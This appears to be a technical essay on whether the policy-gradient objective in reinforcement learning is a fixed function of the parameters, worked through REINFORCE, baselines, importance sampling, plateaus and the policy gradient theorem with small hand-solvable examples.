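# Is the Policy-Gradient Objective a Fixed Function of the Parameters?

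## What it means for a training objective to be fixed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards. Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that store the agent's behaviour in adjustable numbers called parameters (in a neural network, its weights). After each batch of experience, they adjust the parameters in a direction that should raise the average reward. The oldest well-known policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams described in 1988 and 1992. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues later proved the theorem behind most modern versions in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000). Engineers have since used these methods to train game-playing systems, robots and language models.

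Policy-gradient training gets its data from a different source than supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers. A program that learns to label photographs usually works from photographs collected beforehand, and nothing it does will alter them. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, standard machine-learning theory assumes that a model's predictions cannot affect the process that generates the data. A policy-gradient learner produces its own data, so when its parameters change, it acts differently, ends up in different situations and collects different rewards.

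A training objective measures how well the model does at each setting of the parameters. It is fixed if the value at each setting stays the same throughout training. This is plainly true when the dataset is fixed. It is also true of plain policy-gradient training, even though the data change with every update, provided that a few conditions hold. Some real training set-ups break these conditions.

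### Policy, return and J(θ)

At each step of a reinforcement-learning task, the agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment produces a reward and the next state. The policy π_θ, with parameters θ, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward of an episode. Many methods discount each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

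Chance enters at every step, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The quantity to maximize is therefore an average:

J(θ) = the average return when the policy with parameters θ acts in the task.

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the probability of each episode in this average by multiplying the probability of its first state by two factors for every step: the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The parameters appear only in the policy's factors.

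In a task small enough to solve by hand, an agent chooses a number a, receives the reward −(a − 3)², and the episode ends. Its policy draws a from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The expected reward is J(θ) = −(θ − 3)² − 1, where the final −1 comes from the variance of a. So J(0) = −10 and J(2) = −2. An agent at θ = 0 mostly chooses numbers between −2 and 2, and an agent at θ = 2 mostly chooses numbers between 0 and 4. They collect quite different data, but both values of J lie on the same parabola. J(θ) is already an average over the data that θ would produce, so when the data change because θ changes, the learner moves to another point on the same curve.

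### When J depends on θ alone

An objective is fixed if its value at θ depends only on θ, not on when training reaches θ or which parameters came before.

J is fixed only if the task stays the same during training, including the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards and the distribution of starting states. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, make the stricter assumption that no component of the task depends on θ. They also assume that rewards are bounded and episodes are certain to end, so that the average return exists. For J to have a gradient, the action probabilities must also vary smoothly with θ.

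Each episode also has to start afresh, so ordinary code resets the environment before each one. If a robot instead starts each morning wherever it stopped the night before, the return of today's policy depends on where yesterday's policy left the robot, and a single θ can have two different values. The objective can still be fixed without resets. For tasks that never end, Sutton and colleagues rank policies by their long-run average reward per step. They assume that under any given policy the agent settles into a steady pattern of visits to states, whatever state it started in. The average then doesn't depend on the starting state, so it is again a function of θ alone.

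An objective can be fixed even if the learner changes its environment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner study predictive models that change the population they make predictions about, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. In their basic framework, deploying the same model always produces the same data distribution. They call this response stateless, and under it the objective is still a fixed function of the parameters. The objective stops being fixed if the response also depends on earlier deployments, or if the task drifts over time independently of the learner.

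### Estimators and the expected update

The gradient ∇J(θ) lists the slope of J with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which J rises fastest. A learner can seldom calculate it, because that would require averaging over every possible episode, so it uses a gradient estimator computed from a few sampled episodes. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, stress that an estimator is a random variable, so its value changes with the samples. An estimator is unbiased if its values average out to the true gradient over many repetitions.

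In the number-naming task, REINFORCE estimates the slope of J by multiplying the reward by (a − θ). At θ = 0 the true slope is 6. If the agent names 1, the reward is −4 and the estimate is −4, which pushes θ away from the best answer. If it names −1, the reward is −16 and the estimate is +16. Neither estimate is close to 6, but their average is 6, and so is the expected estimate over all the numbers the agent could name.

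That average, taken over all samples that could be drawn at θ, is the expected update F(θ). Here F(θ) = ∇J(θ), but many commonly used algorithms change the update so that the two are no longer equal.

Some of the impression that the objective changes during training comes from the code. Policy-gradient programs usually define a "loss" from the latest batch of episodes and pass it to the same software that trains supervised models. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its Spinning Up tutorial, warns that this isn't a loss in the usual sense. Its gradient matches that of J (with the sign reversed) only at the parameters that produced the batch. After one step the gradients no longer match, and continuing to minimize the loss on the same batch may ruin the policy. The loss does change during training, because the program builds a new one for every batch. The tutorial tells readers to monitor J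 instead, by tracking the average return.

### Where the gradient comes from

The parameters can affect an average score by changing the data or by changing the score that a given piece of data receives. To separate these two effects, let D(φ, θ) be the expected score when parameters φ generate the data and parameters θ are being evaluated. The true objective uses the same parameters for both, so J(θ) = D(θ, θ).

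The device comes from the study of models that influence their own data. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, put the data slot first, as here; Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, put it second. A small change in θ moves both slots at once, and the chain rule adds up the two effects:

∇J(θ) = ∇_φ D(φ, θ) + ∇_θ D(φ, θ), with both terms taken at φ = θ.

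It is the same rule that makes the derivative of x·x equal to x + x.

In supervised learning with a fixed dataset, φ has no effect, so the first term is zero and the whole gradient comes through the scored slot. In plain reinforcement learning, the whole gradient comes through φ, because an episode's return is fixed once the episode ends, whichever parameters are then evaluated on it. In the number-naming task, for example, D(φ, θ) = −(φ − 3)² − 1, which doesn't contain θ. A learner that treated its data as given and differentiated only the scored slot would get a slope of zero everywhere and never improve.

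The data's dependence on the learner is compatible with a fixed objective, and the entire gradient comes from it. It also adds noise, because the learner sees only a handful of the episodes its policy could have produced. The course notes *Policy Gradient Methods* point out that the effect of a policy change on the states an agent visits is typically unknown. The log-derivative trick avoids this problem by rewriting the gradient of an average as an average that can be estimated from samples.

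Many problems have both terms. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) contains a case that can be worked by hand. A model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a feature X that is either +1 or −1, and θ sets how strongly the prediction leans on X. Predictions are partly self-fulfilling: the stronger the deployed model's lean, the more the outcome really does follow X. The expected squared error, which the learner wants to make small, is

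D(φ, θ) = ¼ + θ² − 2εφθ − 2μθ,

where μ is the strength of the link between X and the outcome before anyone publishes a prediction, and ε is the strength of the self-fulfilling effect. Put μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. A learner that follows only the scored slot, and collects new data after every step, comes to rest at θ ≈ 0.27 with an error of about 0.179. With the data term included, the minimum is at θ = 0.4, where the error is 0.170. The true objective was a fixed function all along, and the first learner was following something other than its gradient.

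How a gradient divides between the two slots depends partly on how the sampling is written. The number-naming agent could produce its answer by drawing z from a bell curve with centre 0 and then adding θ. If z counts as the data, the data distribution doesn't depend on θ. θ then appears only in the score, −(θ + z − 3)², so the whole gradient comes through the scored slot. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, note that such rewriting is possible in some models, in either direction. To use the rewritten gradient, a learner must know how the reward varies with the action, and in reinforcement learning it often doesn't. J is the same function either way, which is perhaps the simplest reason to think that self-generated data do not by themselves stop an objective from being fixed.

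### A test for gradients

Given only an expected update F, we can ask whether it is the gradient of any function, whether J or another.

If F is the gradient of some height function H, then its i-th component is the slope of H in the direction θ_i. Differentiate that component with respect to θ_j and the result is a second derivative of H. For smooth functions the order of differentiation makes no difference (this is the Clairaut–Schwarz theorem), so a smooth F can be a gradient only if

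∂F_i/∂θ_j = ∂F_j/∂θ_i for every pair of parameters.

With two parameters, x and y, the update (y, x) is the gradient of xy. The derivative of its first component with respect to y and the derivative of its second component with respect to x are both 1. For the update (−y, x), these derivatives are −1 and 1. Because they differ, this update is not the gradient of any function.

A walk shows what has gone wrong. At (1, 0) the update (−y, x) points straight up the page, at (0, 1) it points left, and a walker who follows it continuously goes round the circle and arrives back at (1, 0). If the update were the gradient of a height function, every part of that walk would have been uphill, yet the walker finishes at the height where the walk began. No landscape allows that. (With steps of finite size the walker doesn't even stay on the circle. A step size of 0.1 carries it outward by about half a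 percent per step.)

Nota and Thomas apply this test to a widely used version of the policy-gradient update. A smooth update that passes at every point of an unrestricted parameter space is the gradient of some function, but not necessarily of J. With a single parameter, there are no pairs to compare, and every continuous update is the slope of some function. The learner that settled at 0.27 was following the slope of a function with its minimum in the wrong place.

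### Selection and control

Fixedness also matters to the distinction between two kinds of optimization in *Selection vs Control*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. A selection process, such as a search through possible designs, can try any option directly and gets feedback on how good it is. The quality of an option does not depend on earlier choices, and only the final output counts. A controller, such as a missile guidance system, follows a single path. Its alternatives are things that might have happened, and each decision affects which possibilities remain.

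The feature of selection most relevant to policy gradients is that an option's quality does not change. If the options are settings of θ and their quality is J(θ), this means that J is fixed. The quality of an action within an episode may not be fixed, because earlier actions can change its value. Demski also allows that a search can be selection even if it considers only small modifications of its current option, because the other options remain available. A fixed J is not enough to establish whether training as a whole is selection.

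We can ask three questions about any training method. Does a fixed function of the parameters exist, given any changes in the task, rewards and starting conditions during training? Is the expected update the gradient of that function? Does the random run, with its sampling noise, reach the same parameters as it would by following the expected update?

Answering yes to the first two questions doesn't settle the third. Nota and Thomas cite the standard guarantee that, with unbiased gradient estimates, the gradient converges to zero if J is bounded above and the smoothness, step sizes and noise meet suitable conditions. Any finite point that the parameters keep returning close to is then a stationary point of J. That point can be a local maximum well below the best one, and the parameters may also grow without bound and have no such point. Two runs from the same θ, on the same fixed J, can end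 in different places because their early samples differed.

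## A two-action choice learned with REINFORCE

REINFORCE is easiest to follow in a task with a single choice between two actions. One action always earns a reward of 1, the other always earns 0, and the episode then ends. (Researchers call one-choice tasks like this bandits, after the slot machine.) The agent doesn't know in advance which action pays. Its policy has one parameter θ, and it picks the good action with probability

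p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0 the agent picks the good action half the time. At θ ≈ −2.2 it does so one time in ten, and at θ ≈ −4.6 one time in a hundred.

The average reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, so J(θ) = p. J is an S-shaped curve in θ that climbs from near 0 to near 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.1.

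Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks built from units of this kind. Williams observes that in a task that stays the same, the expected reward is a "well-defined, deterministic function" of the weights, though the learner doesn't know the function. The agent here doesn't know its function either, because the slope is p(1 − p) only when the rewards are 1 and 0, and the agent sees only the reward for the action it takes.

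### The log-derivative trick

The log-derivative trick gets the slope from sampled actions alone. Start with J as a sum over the actions a, where r(a) is the reward for action a:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) r(a).

The rewards don't contain θ, so differentiating affects only the probabilities:

dJ/dθ = Σ r(a) · dπ_θ(a)/dθ.

The agent can't estimate this sum by acting, because the factors dπ_θ(a)/dθ are not probabilities. (They add up to zero.) Multiplying and dividing each term by π_θ(a) puts a probability back in front:

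dJ/dθ = Σ π_θ(a) · r(a) · [dπ_θ(a)/dθ] / π_θ(a).

The last fraction is the derivative of log π_θ(a), so

dJ/dθ = Σ π_θ(a) · r(a) · d log π_θ(a)/dθ.

This is an average over the actions that the current policy would take. The agent can act once, multiply the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of its action, and get an unbiased estimate of the slope. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives a more general form of the identity, which holds for the average of any function F(z) when θ controls the distribution of z and F doesn't contain θ.

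With the sigmoid policy, the derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for the good action and −p for the bad one. At p = 0.1, the good action earns a reward of 1 and gives a gradient estimate of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The bad action earns no reward, so its estimate is 0. The agent picks the good action with probability 0.1, so the average estimate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which equals the slope of J. On average, nine choices in ten leave the parameter unchanged, and the remaining one moves it ten times as far as a step using the true slope would.

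Williams proves that the average update equals the gradient times the learning rate in networks of any size, if all the weights share one learning rate. If the rates differ, the average update is no longer proportional to the gradient, but it still never points downhill. The name REINFORCE abbreviates the update formula: reward increment = nonnegative factor × offset reinforcement × characteristic eligibility. The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the characteristic eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a number called the baseline.

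### Baselines

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change the average estimate. The subtraction adds a term equal to −b times the average of d log π_θ(a)/dθ. That average is Σ dπ_θ(a)/dθ, the derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. This derivative is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The result holds as long as b is independent of the action just sampled, so b can depend on θ or on earlier rewards.

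At p = 0.1, four different baselines give these estimates:

| Baseline | Estimate after the good action | Estimate after the bad action | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

With b = 0.5, for instance, the bad action earns 0.5 less than the baseline. Its log-derivative is −0.1, so the product is +0.05, and the agent learns from choosing the bad action too. With b = 0.9 the noise vanishes, but choosing that baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance.

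So all four learners have the same objective and the same expected update, but their individual runs differ. Williams points out that with any baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better action more likely, whichever action the agent samples, so here θ rises at every step. With b = 0, θ rises after each success and otherwise stays the same. With b = −1, every sample of the worse action makes that action more likely. In some variants of the update, this can leave a run permanently stuck on the worse action, as *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves for the natural policy gradient.

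### The loss in the code is not J

The batch loss in a REINFORCE program is usually the reward times the log-probability of the sampled action, with a minus sign. In the two-action task, suppose the agent collects a large batch at p = 0.1. A tenth of the samples have reward 1, so apart from the minus sign the program's quantity is

L(θ) = 0.1 × log σ(θ).

The 0.1 records how the agent behaved when it collected the batch, and it stays at 0.1 when θ changes. J and L have little in common:

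| | J | L |
|---|---|---|
| Value at p = 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.23 |
| Slope at p = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Second derivative at p = 0.1 | 0.072 | −0.009 |
| Slope at p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The slopes agree only at p = 0.1, and even there J curves upwards and L curves downwards. The second derivative of J is the average of the reward times the sum of the squared log-derivative and the second derivative of the log-probability, which here is 0.1 × (0.81 − 0.09) = 0.072. Differentiating L twice leaves out the squared term because the program holds the sampling probability constant, so the result is 0.1 × (−0.09) = −0.009.

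Repeated steps on the same data can ruin a policy. If the batch is a single bad action and the baseline is −1, the program's quantity is log(1 − p). This approaches its maximum as p goes to 0, so repeated steps push the agent toward never picking the good action.

L is not the objective here, though it is easily mistaken for it because the same formula is the objective in supervised learning, where the log-probabilities belong to a fixed set of examples. If the agent reaches p = 0.5 and collects new data, the factor in front of the logarithm in L becomes 0.5, while J remains the same function.

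### Old samples still measure J

If J moved when the policy changed, data from an earlier policy would be no guide to its present value. But suppose the agent collects its samples at p = 0.5 and we want J at p = 0.1. The policy at p = 0.1 picks the good action a fifth as often as the old one did (0.1/0.5 = 0.2) and the bad action 1.8 times as often (0.9/0.5). Weight each old sample by its ratio, and the average weighted reward is

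0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0 = 0.1,

which is J at p = 0.1. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The same batch gives J at every other θ as well, with different weights, so data from one policy are enough to trace the entire curve. It also gives the slopes: at p = 0.1 the weighted REINFORCE estimate averages 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The method works only if the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. The weighted reward then has the correct average, but its standard deviation depends heavily on whether p rises or falls. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.1 per sample, compared with 0.3 for fresh samples at p = 0.1. When p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the weight on the good action is 50 and the standard deviation is about 5, ten times that of fresh samples.

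REINFORCE already contains a weight of this sort. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) estimate every action's reward from one sample. They divide the observed reward by the probability of the sampled action and set the other estimates to 0. At p = 0.1, a success gives an estimated reward of 10 for the good action, and over many samples the estimates average to the true value of 1. Multiplying the difference between the two estimated rewards, 10 − 0, by p(1 − p) gives 0.9, which is the REINFORCE estimate. This estimate stays bounded however small p becomes, because the factor p in the slope cancels the division by p.

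### Fixing the random numbers

The agent can also choose by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and picking the good action if u is below σ(θ). The agent behaves as before, and J(θ), the probability that u falls below σ(θ), is still p. As with the bell-curve draws in the number-naming task, the distribution of u doesn't depend on θ.

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) builds a training method on this idea. A simulator normally calls a random-number generator whenever it needs a random outcome. PEGASUS makes the random numbers an explicit input, so that the state, the action and the number together determine the next state. It draws a set of scenarios in advance, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers, and runs every candidate policy on the same scenarios. The average return over the scenarios is a deterministic function of the policy, so evaluating a policy twice gives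 the same result.

With enough scenarios, that function comes close to J. For tasks with two actions, Ng and Jordan show that a moderate number of scenarios makes the estimate accurate for all policies in the class at once, with high probability. The number needed depends on the complexity of the policy class, not on the number of states. In the two-action choice, the estimate at θ is the fraction of the drawn numbers that lie below σ(θ). With 1,000 numbers, there is at least a 98% chance that the estimate is within 0.05 of J at every θ. The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many actions. Ng and Jordan construct a task in which every policy is worth exactly 0, yet for any finite set of scenarios, some policy has an estimated value of 1.

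Differentiating the sampled return directly, with the random numbers fixed and without the log-derivative trick, does not give the gradient of J. For a single random number u, the return is 0 when σ(θ) is below u and 1 when it is above, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Averaging 1,000 such steps gives a staircase, whose slope is also zero almost everywhere. J is smooth only because it averages over infinitely many steps at different places, and its slope is p(1 − p) even though the slopes of the individual steps average to 0. REINFORCE avoids this problem because it differentiates the probability of the action, which varies smoothly with θ even though the sampled action jumps.

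Differentiating the sampled return works if the action varies smoothly with the parameter, as it does in the number-naming task. Williams notes that the approach fails for units with a yes-or-no output. Ng and Jordan have a similar problem with rewards that jump from 0 to 1 when the agent enters a goal region. They suggest smoothing the reward, or calculating when within a time step the agent arrives and discounting accordingly. In their main experiment, a simulated bicycle had to reach a goal one kilometre away. They used only 30 scenarios and something close to gradient ascent, and capped the step length to avoid problems near the remaining jumps. In ten trials, the median ride was between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres long, compared with about 7 kilometres in other researchers' earlier work.

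### Flat stretches of J

The agent's influence on its data does affect the shape of J. The slope p(1 − p) approaches 0 as p approaches 0, where the agent has the most to learn. At p = 0.01, the slope is 0.0099. The factor 1 − p comes from the log-derivative, and the factor p is the probability that the agent tries the good action.

To see how much time this costs, remove the sampling noise and let θ follow the exact slope continuously, so that dθ/dt = p(1 − p). Since p itself changes at p(1 − p) times the speed of θ,

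dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Integrating this equation gives the time to reach p = 0.5, which is about 13 units from p = 0.1 and about 108 from p = 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, a unit is roughly ten updates. For small starting p, the time is close to 1/p, so it grows exponentially as the starting θ becomes more negative.

A supervised learner given the right answer would maximize log p, whose slope is 1 − p, and would need fewer than 6 units to climb from p = 0.01. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) make this comparison in *Ray Interference* and trace the extra factor p to on-policy data, which come from the current policy. They also show that the factor changes if the agent picks an action at random 10% of the time. In the two-action task, the agent would then try the good action with probability 0.9p + 0.05, which is still 0.05 at p = 0, and the climb from p = 0.01 would take about 42 units.

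That speed-up depends on using the mixed samples without weights. The expected update is then (0.9p + 0.05)(1 − p), which is the slope of 0.9p + 0.05 log p, so the agent is climbing a different fixed function. Importance weights would restore both the slope of J and the long wait. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, a 2025 paper, proves a similar result for training on logged data. For any objective linear in the action probabilities, there are problems in which gradient ascent stays in a poor region for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. This kind of flatness is a property of the objective, and better data alone won't remove it.

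With three actions the delay can be much longer. The usual policy for several actions is the softmax, which gives each action its own parameter, or logit, and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that logit. Under the exact gradient, each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, the action's reward minus the policy's average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) tests rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 from two starting points, both with probability 0.94 on the worst action. When the best action started with probability 0.05 and the second-best with 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to get close to optimal.

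The formula for the logits explains the gap. At the second starting point the average reward is 0.149, so the best action's logit rises at 0.01 × 0.851 ≈ 0.009 and the second-best action's at 0.05 × 0.751 ≈ 0.038. The second-best action therefore comes to dominate, which leaves the best action rare and only slightly better than average. These runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy eventually reaches the optimum from any start, with a shortfall of at most 1/(c²t) after t steps, where c is the lowest probability that the best action has along the way. If c is 0.01, the bound is 10,000/t, which is too loose to be useful for the first 10,000 steps.

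Sharing parameters between situations also creates plateaus. Schaul and colleagues analyse an agent that faces two situations with different correct actions, where one shared parameter favours the same action in both. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time in the first situation and 50% of the time in the second. By their equations, its success in the first is falling at a rate of 0.006 while its total performance rises at 0.096. The agent learns the second situation, then has to learn the first from an even flatter part of the curve. In their simulations from low initial performance, a fifth of the runs had a period when total performance rose by no more than 0.00001 per unit of time. They caution that many deep reinforcement-learning systems show no visible plateaus.

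In tasks with several steps, the wait can grow exponentially (*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, 2021). Language models also have flat regions. According to *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of the model's answers hardly vary, even if those answers are poor. The two-action task is a special case, because p(1 − p) is also the variance of its reward. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on problems that require a long chain of steps. At the start of training, the model's success rate is at chance level, but the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain.

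Sampling adds another obstacle. At p = 0.01, a batch of 69 choices has an even chance of containing no success, in which case REINFORCE without a baseline leaves the parameters unchanged. Davis and Recht conclude that a language model must already produce some correct answers before training on correct answers can help. A small fraction can be enough. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took a small model from about 2.5% correct on arithmetic puzzles to between 74% and 80%, depending on the algorithm, by rewarding only correct answers. Presumably it helped that J was an average over many puzzles, some easier than others.

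One remedy, studied by Mei and colleagues, is to add to the objective a bonus for randomness equal to τ times the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices). Exact gradient ascent then converges exponentially fast, but to a different optimum. In the two-action task, the new objective is again a fixed function of θ. It peaks at θ = 1/τ, whereas J always increases with θ. For τ = 0.1, the agent at the peak picks the good action 99.995% of the time.

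Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep J unchanged but modify the update. They weight each action's contribution to the gradient by a factor that depends on the action's advantage and rarity, so that rare, bad actions contribute little. On the three-action problem, their method escapes from the bad starting point far sooner than plain policy gradient. However, the expected update is no longer the gradient of J, and they give an example with shared parameters in which the method can converge to a suboptimal policy. The method also wouldn't help in the two-action task. In the limit where it ignores every action with a negative advantage, the expected update there is p(1 − p)², which is smaller than the slope of J, so the agent would take slightly longer to cross the plateau.

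## A two-step task and the policy gradient theorem

The two-action choice has only one state, so the policy can't affect which state the agent is in. In a longer task it can, so changing θ alters the average return both by changing how the agent acts in each state and by changing which states it reaches. The agent usually can't calculate the second effect, but the policy gradient theorem gives the exact gradient of J without any derivative of the state distribution.

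Nota and Thomas use a task with two decisions that is easy to check by hand. The agent starts in state 1. Action a1 pays nothing and leads to state 2, while a2 ends the episode. In state 2, a1 pays 1 and a2 pays 0, and the episode ends either way. Each state has its own parameter, so the agent picks a1 with probability σ(θ₁) in state 1 and σ(θ₂) in state 2. It earns the reward only by picking a1 twice, and the reward comes one step late, so

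J(θ) = γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂).

When γ = 0.9 and θ = (0, 0), both probabilities are 0.5 and J = 0.225. The sigmoid's slope at 0 is 0.25, so each component of the gradient is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1125.

If a learner treats how often it visits each state as fixed and counts only the immediate reward of each action, the θ₁ component becomes 0, because both actions in state 1 give zero immediate reward. The θ₂ component is still 0.1125, so this learner would improve its behaviour in state 2 without learning to go there more often.

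### What the theorem states

The action value Q(s, a) is the average discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its current policy. The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to s in an episode, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. The theorem is then

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) Q(s, a).

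For the two-state task at θ = (0, 0), the quantities are:

| | d | Q for a1 | Q for a2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| State 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The θ₁ component is 1 × 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, and the θ₂ component is 0.45 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1125. Going to state 2 gives no immediate reward, but Q for a1 in state 1 already includes the expected reward from state 2. The effect on later states therefore enters the gradient through the action values.

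### Derivation from the probability of an episode

Write τ for a whole episode of states and actions. Its probability is

P_θ(τ) = p(s₀) Π_t π_θ(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, which leaves

∇log P_θ(τ) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

By the log-derivative trick, ∇J is the average of the episode's return multiplied by this sum.

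In the two-state task, only the episode that takes a1 twice has a nonzero return. It has probability 0.25 and return 0.9, and each of its two log-derivatives is 0.5. The gradient estimate from that episode is (0.45, 0.45), so the average over all episodes is (0.1125, 0.1125).

Suppose a1 in state 1 reached state 2 only 80% of the time. The probability of a successful episode would contain a factor of 0.8, but log 0.8 is a constant, so the agent would compute the same (0.45, 0.45) after a success. The agent would succeed in 20% of episodes rather than 25%, so the average would be (0.09, 0.09), which is the correct gradient for the altered task. The agent doesn't need to know the 0.8, because it already affects how often each episode turns up in the data.

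Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, explain that changing the probability of a transition can't influence rewards the agent has already earned. We therefore need to multiply each log-derivative only by the rewards that come after it. Baxter and Bartlett call the proof "not entirely trivial", but we can drop the earlier rewards for the same reason we can subtract a baseline, since they are settled before the agent picks its action. We can then replace the later rewards with their average given the state and action, which is γᵗQ(s_t, a_t). Grouping the steps by state gives the policy gradient theorem.

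### Derivation by unrolling the value function

Sutton and colleagues start from the values instead. The Bellman equation expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Since V(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q(s, a), the product rule gives

∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) Q(s, a) + Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇Q(s, a).

The immediate rewards and transition probabilities don't contain θ, so ∇Q(s, a) is γ times the average of ∇V at the next state. ∇V(s) is therefore a local term, for the change of policy in s itself, plus γ times the average ∇V one step later. That later gradient expands in the same way, and so on to the end of the episode. The local term for a state k steps away has weight γᵏ times the probability of being there after those k steps. If we start from s₀ and add up each state's weights over all k, we get d(s).

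In the two-state task, the process stops after one round. In state 2, ∇V = (0, 0.25). In state 1, the local term is (0.25 × 0.45, 0) = (0.1125, 0). The agent moves to state 2 with probability 0.5, so the discounted later term is 0.45 × (0, 0.25) = (0, 0.1125).

The unrolling also works when the agent can return to earlier states. *Policy Gradient Methods* gives an example in which an agent walks along a corridor of three squares that it can't tell apart, with a reward of −1 per step. In the middle square, the actions left and right are swapped. The only parameter sets the probability p of choosing right, and solving the Bellman equations gives a value of (2p − 4)/(p(1 − p)) at the start. The best p is about 0.59, for a value of −11.6. The value is −44 at p = 0.95 and −82 at p = 0.05, where the agent takes about seven times as many steps as at the best p. How often the agent visits each square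 varies greatly with p, but J is still a single function of p.

### What happened to the derivative of the state distribution

J is also the sum, over states, of d(s) times the average immediate reward in s. Differentiating this expression does produce derivatives of d. In the two-state task, d for state 2 is γσ(θ₁). At θ = (0, 0), its derivative with respect to θ₁ is 0.225, and the average immediate reward in state 2 is 0.5. Their product is 0.1125, the same θ₁ component that the theorem gives using state 1 and its action values.

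Jones (2020), in *A Clearer Proof of the Policy Gradient Theorem*, shows in a few lines why the two calculations always agree. Jones treats each state–action pair as one node. Let Π be the matrix of probabilities of moving between nodes, p₀ the starting distribution, r the rewards, d the visits and q the values. Then

d = dΠ + p₀ and q = Πq + r.

If p₀ and r don't depend on the parameters, differentiating the equation for d gives d′(I − Π) = dΠ′, where I is the identity matrix. The equation for q gives r = (I − Π)q. So

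J′ = d′r = d′(I − Π)q = dΠ′q.

The expression d′r contains the derivative of the visits, and dΠ′q contains only the derivative of the transition probabilities, which the policy controls.

The course notes *Policy Gradient Theorem* (2026) keep the state distribution explicit for longer. They start from an exact formula in which the difference in return between a new policy and an old one is the sum of the old policy's advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes. Differentiating this formula does produce a derivative of the state distribution, but it is multiplied by the average advantage in each state under the old policy, which is zero by definition.

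For example, if the probability of a1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in both states, J rises from 0.225 to 0.324, a gain of 0.099. The old advantages are ±0.225 in state 1 and ±0.5 in state 2, so the new policy gains an average of 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.045 in state 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per visit to state 2. The new policy reaches state 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which makes the total gain 0.045 + 0.54 × 0.1 = 0.099. With the old probability of 0.45, the total would be only 0.09. The missing 0.009 is the change in the probability of reaching state 2 multiplied by the gain there. Both factors shrink with the step, so a step one-tenth the size would make the missing part about a hundred times smaller. The missing part therefore doesn't affect the gradient, though it matters for large steps.

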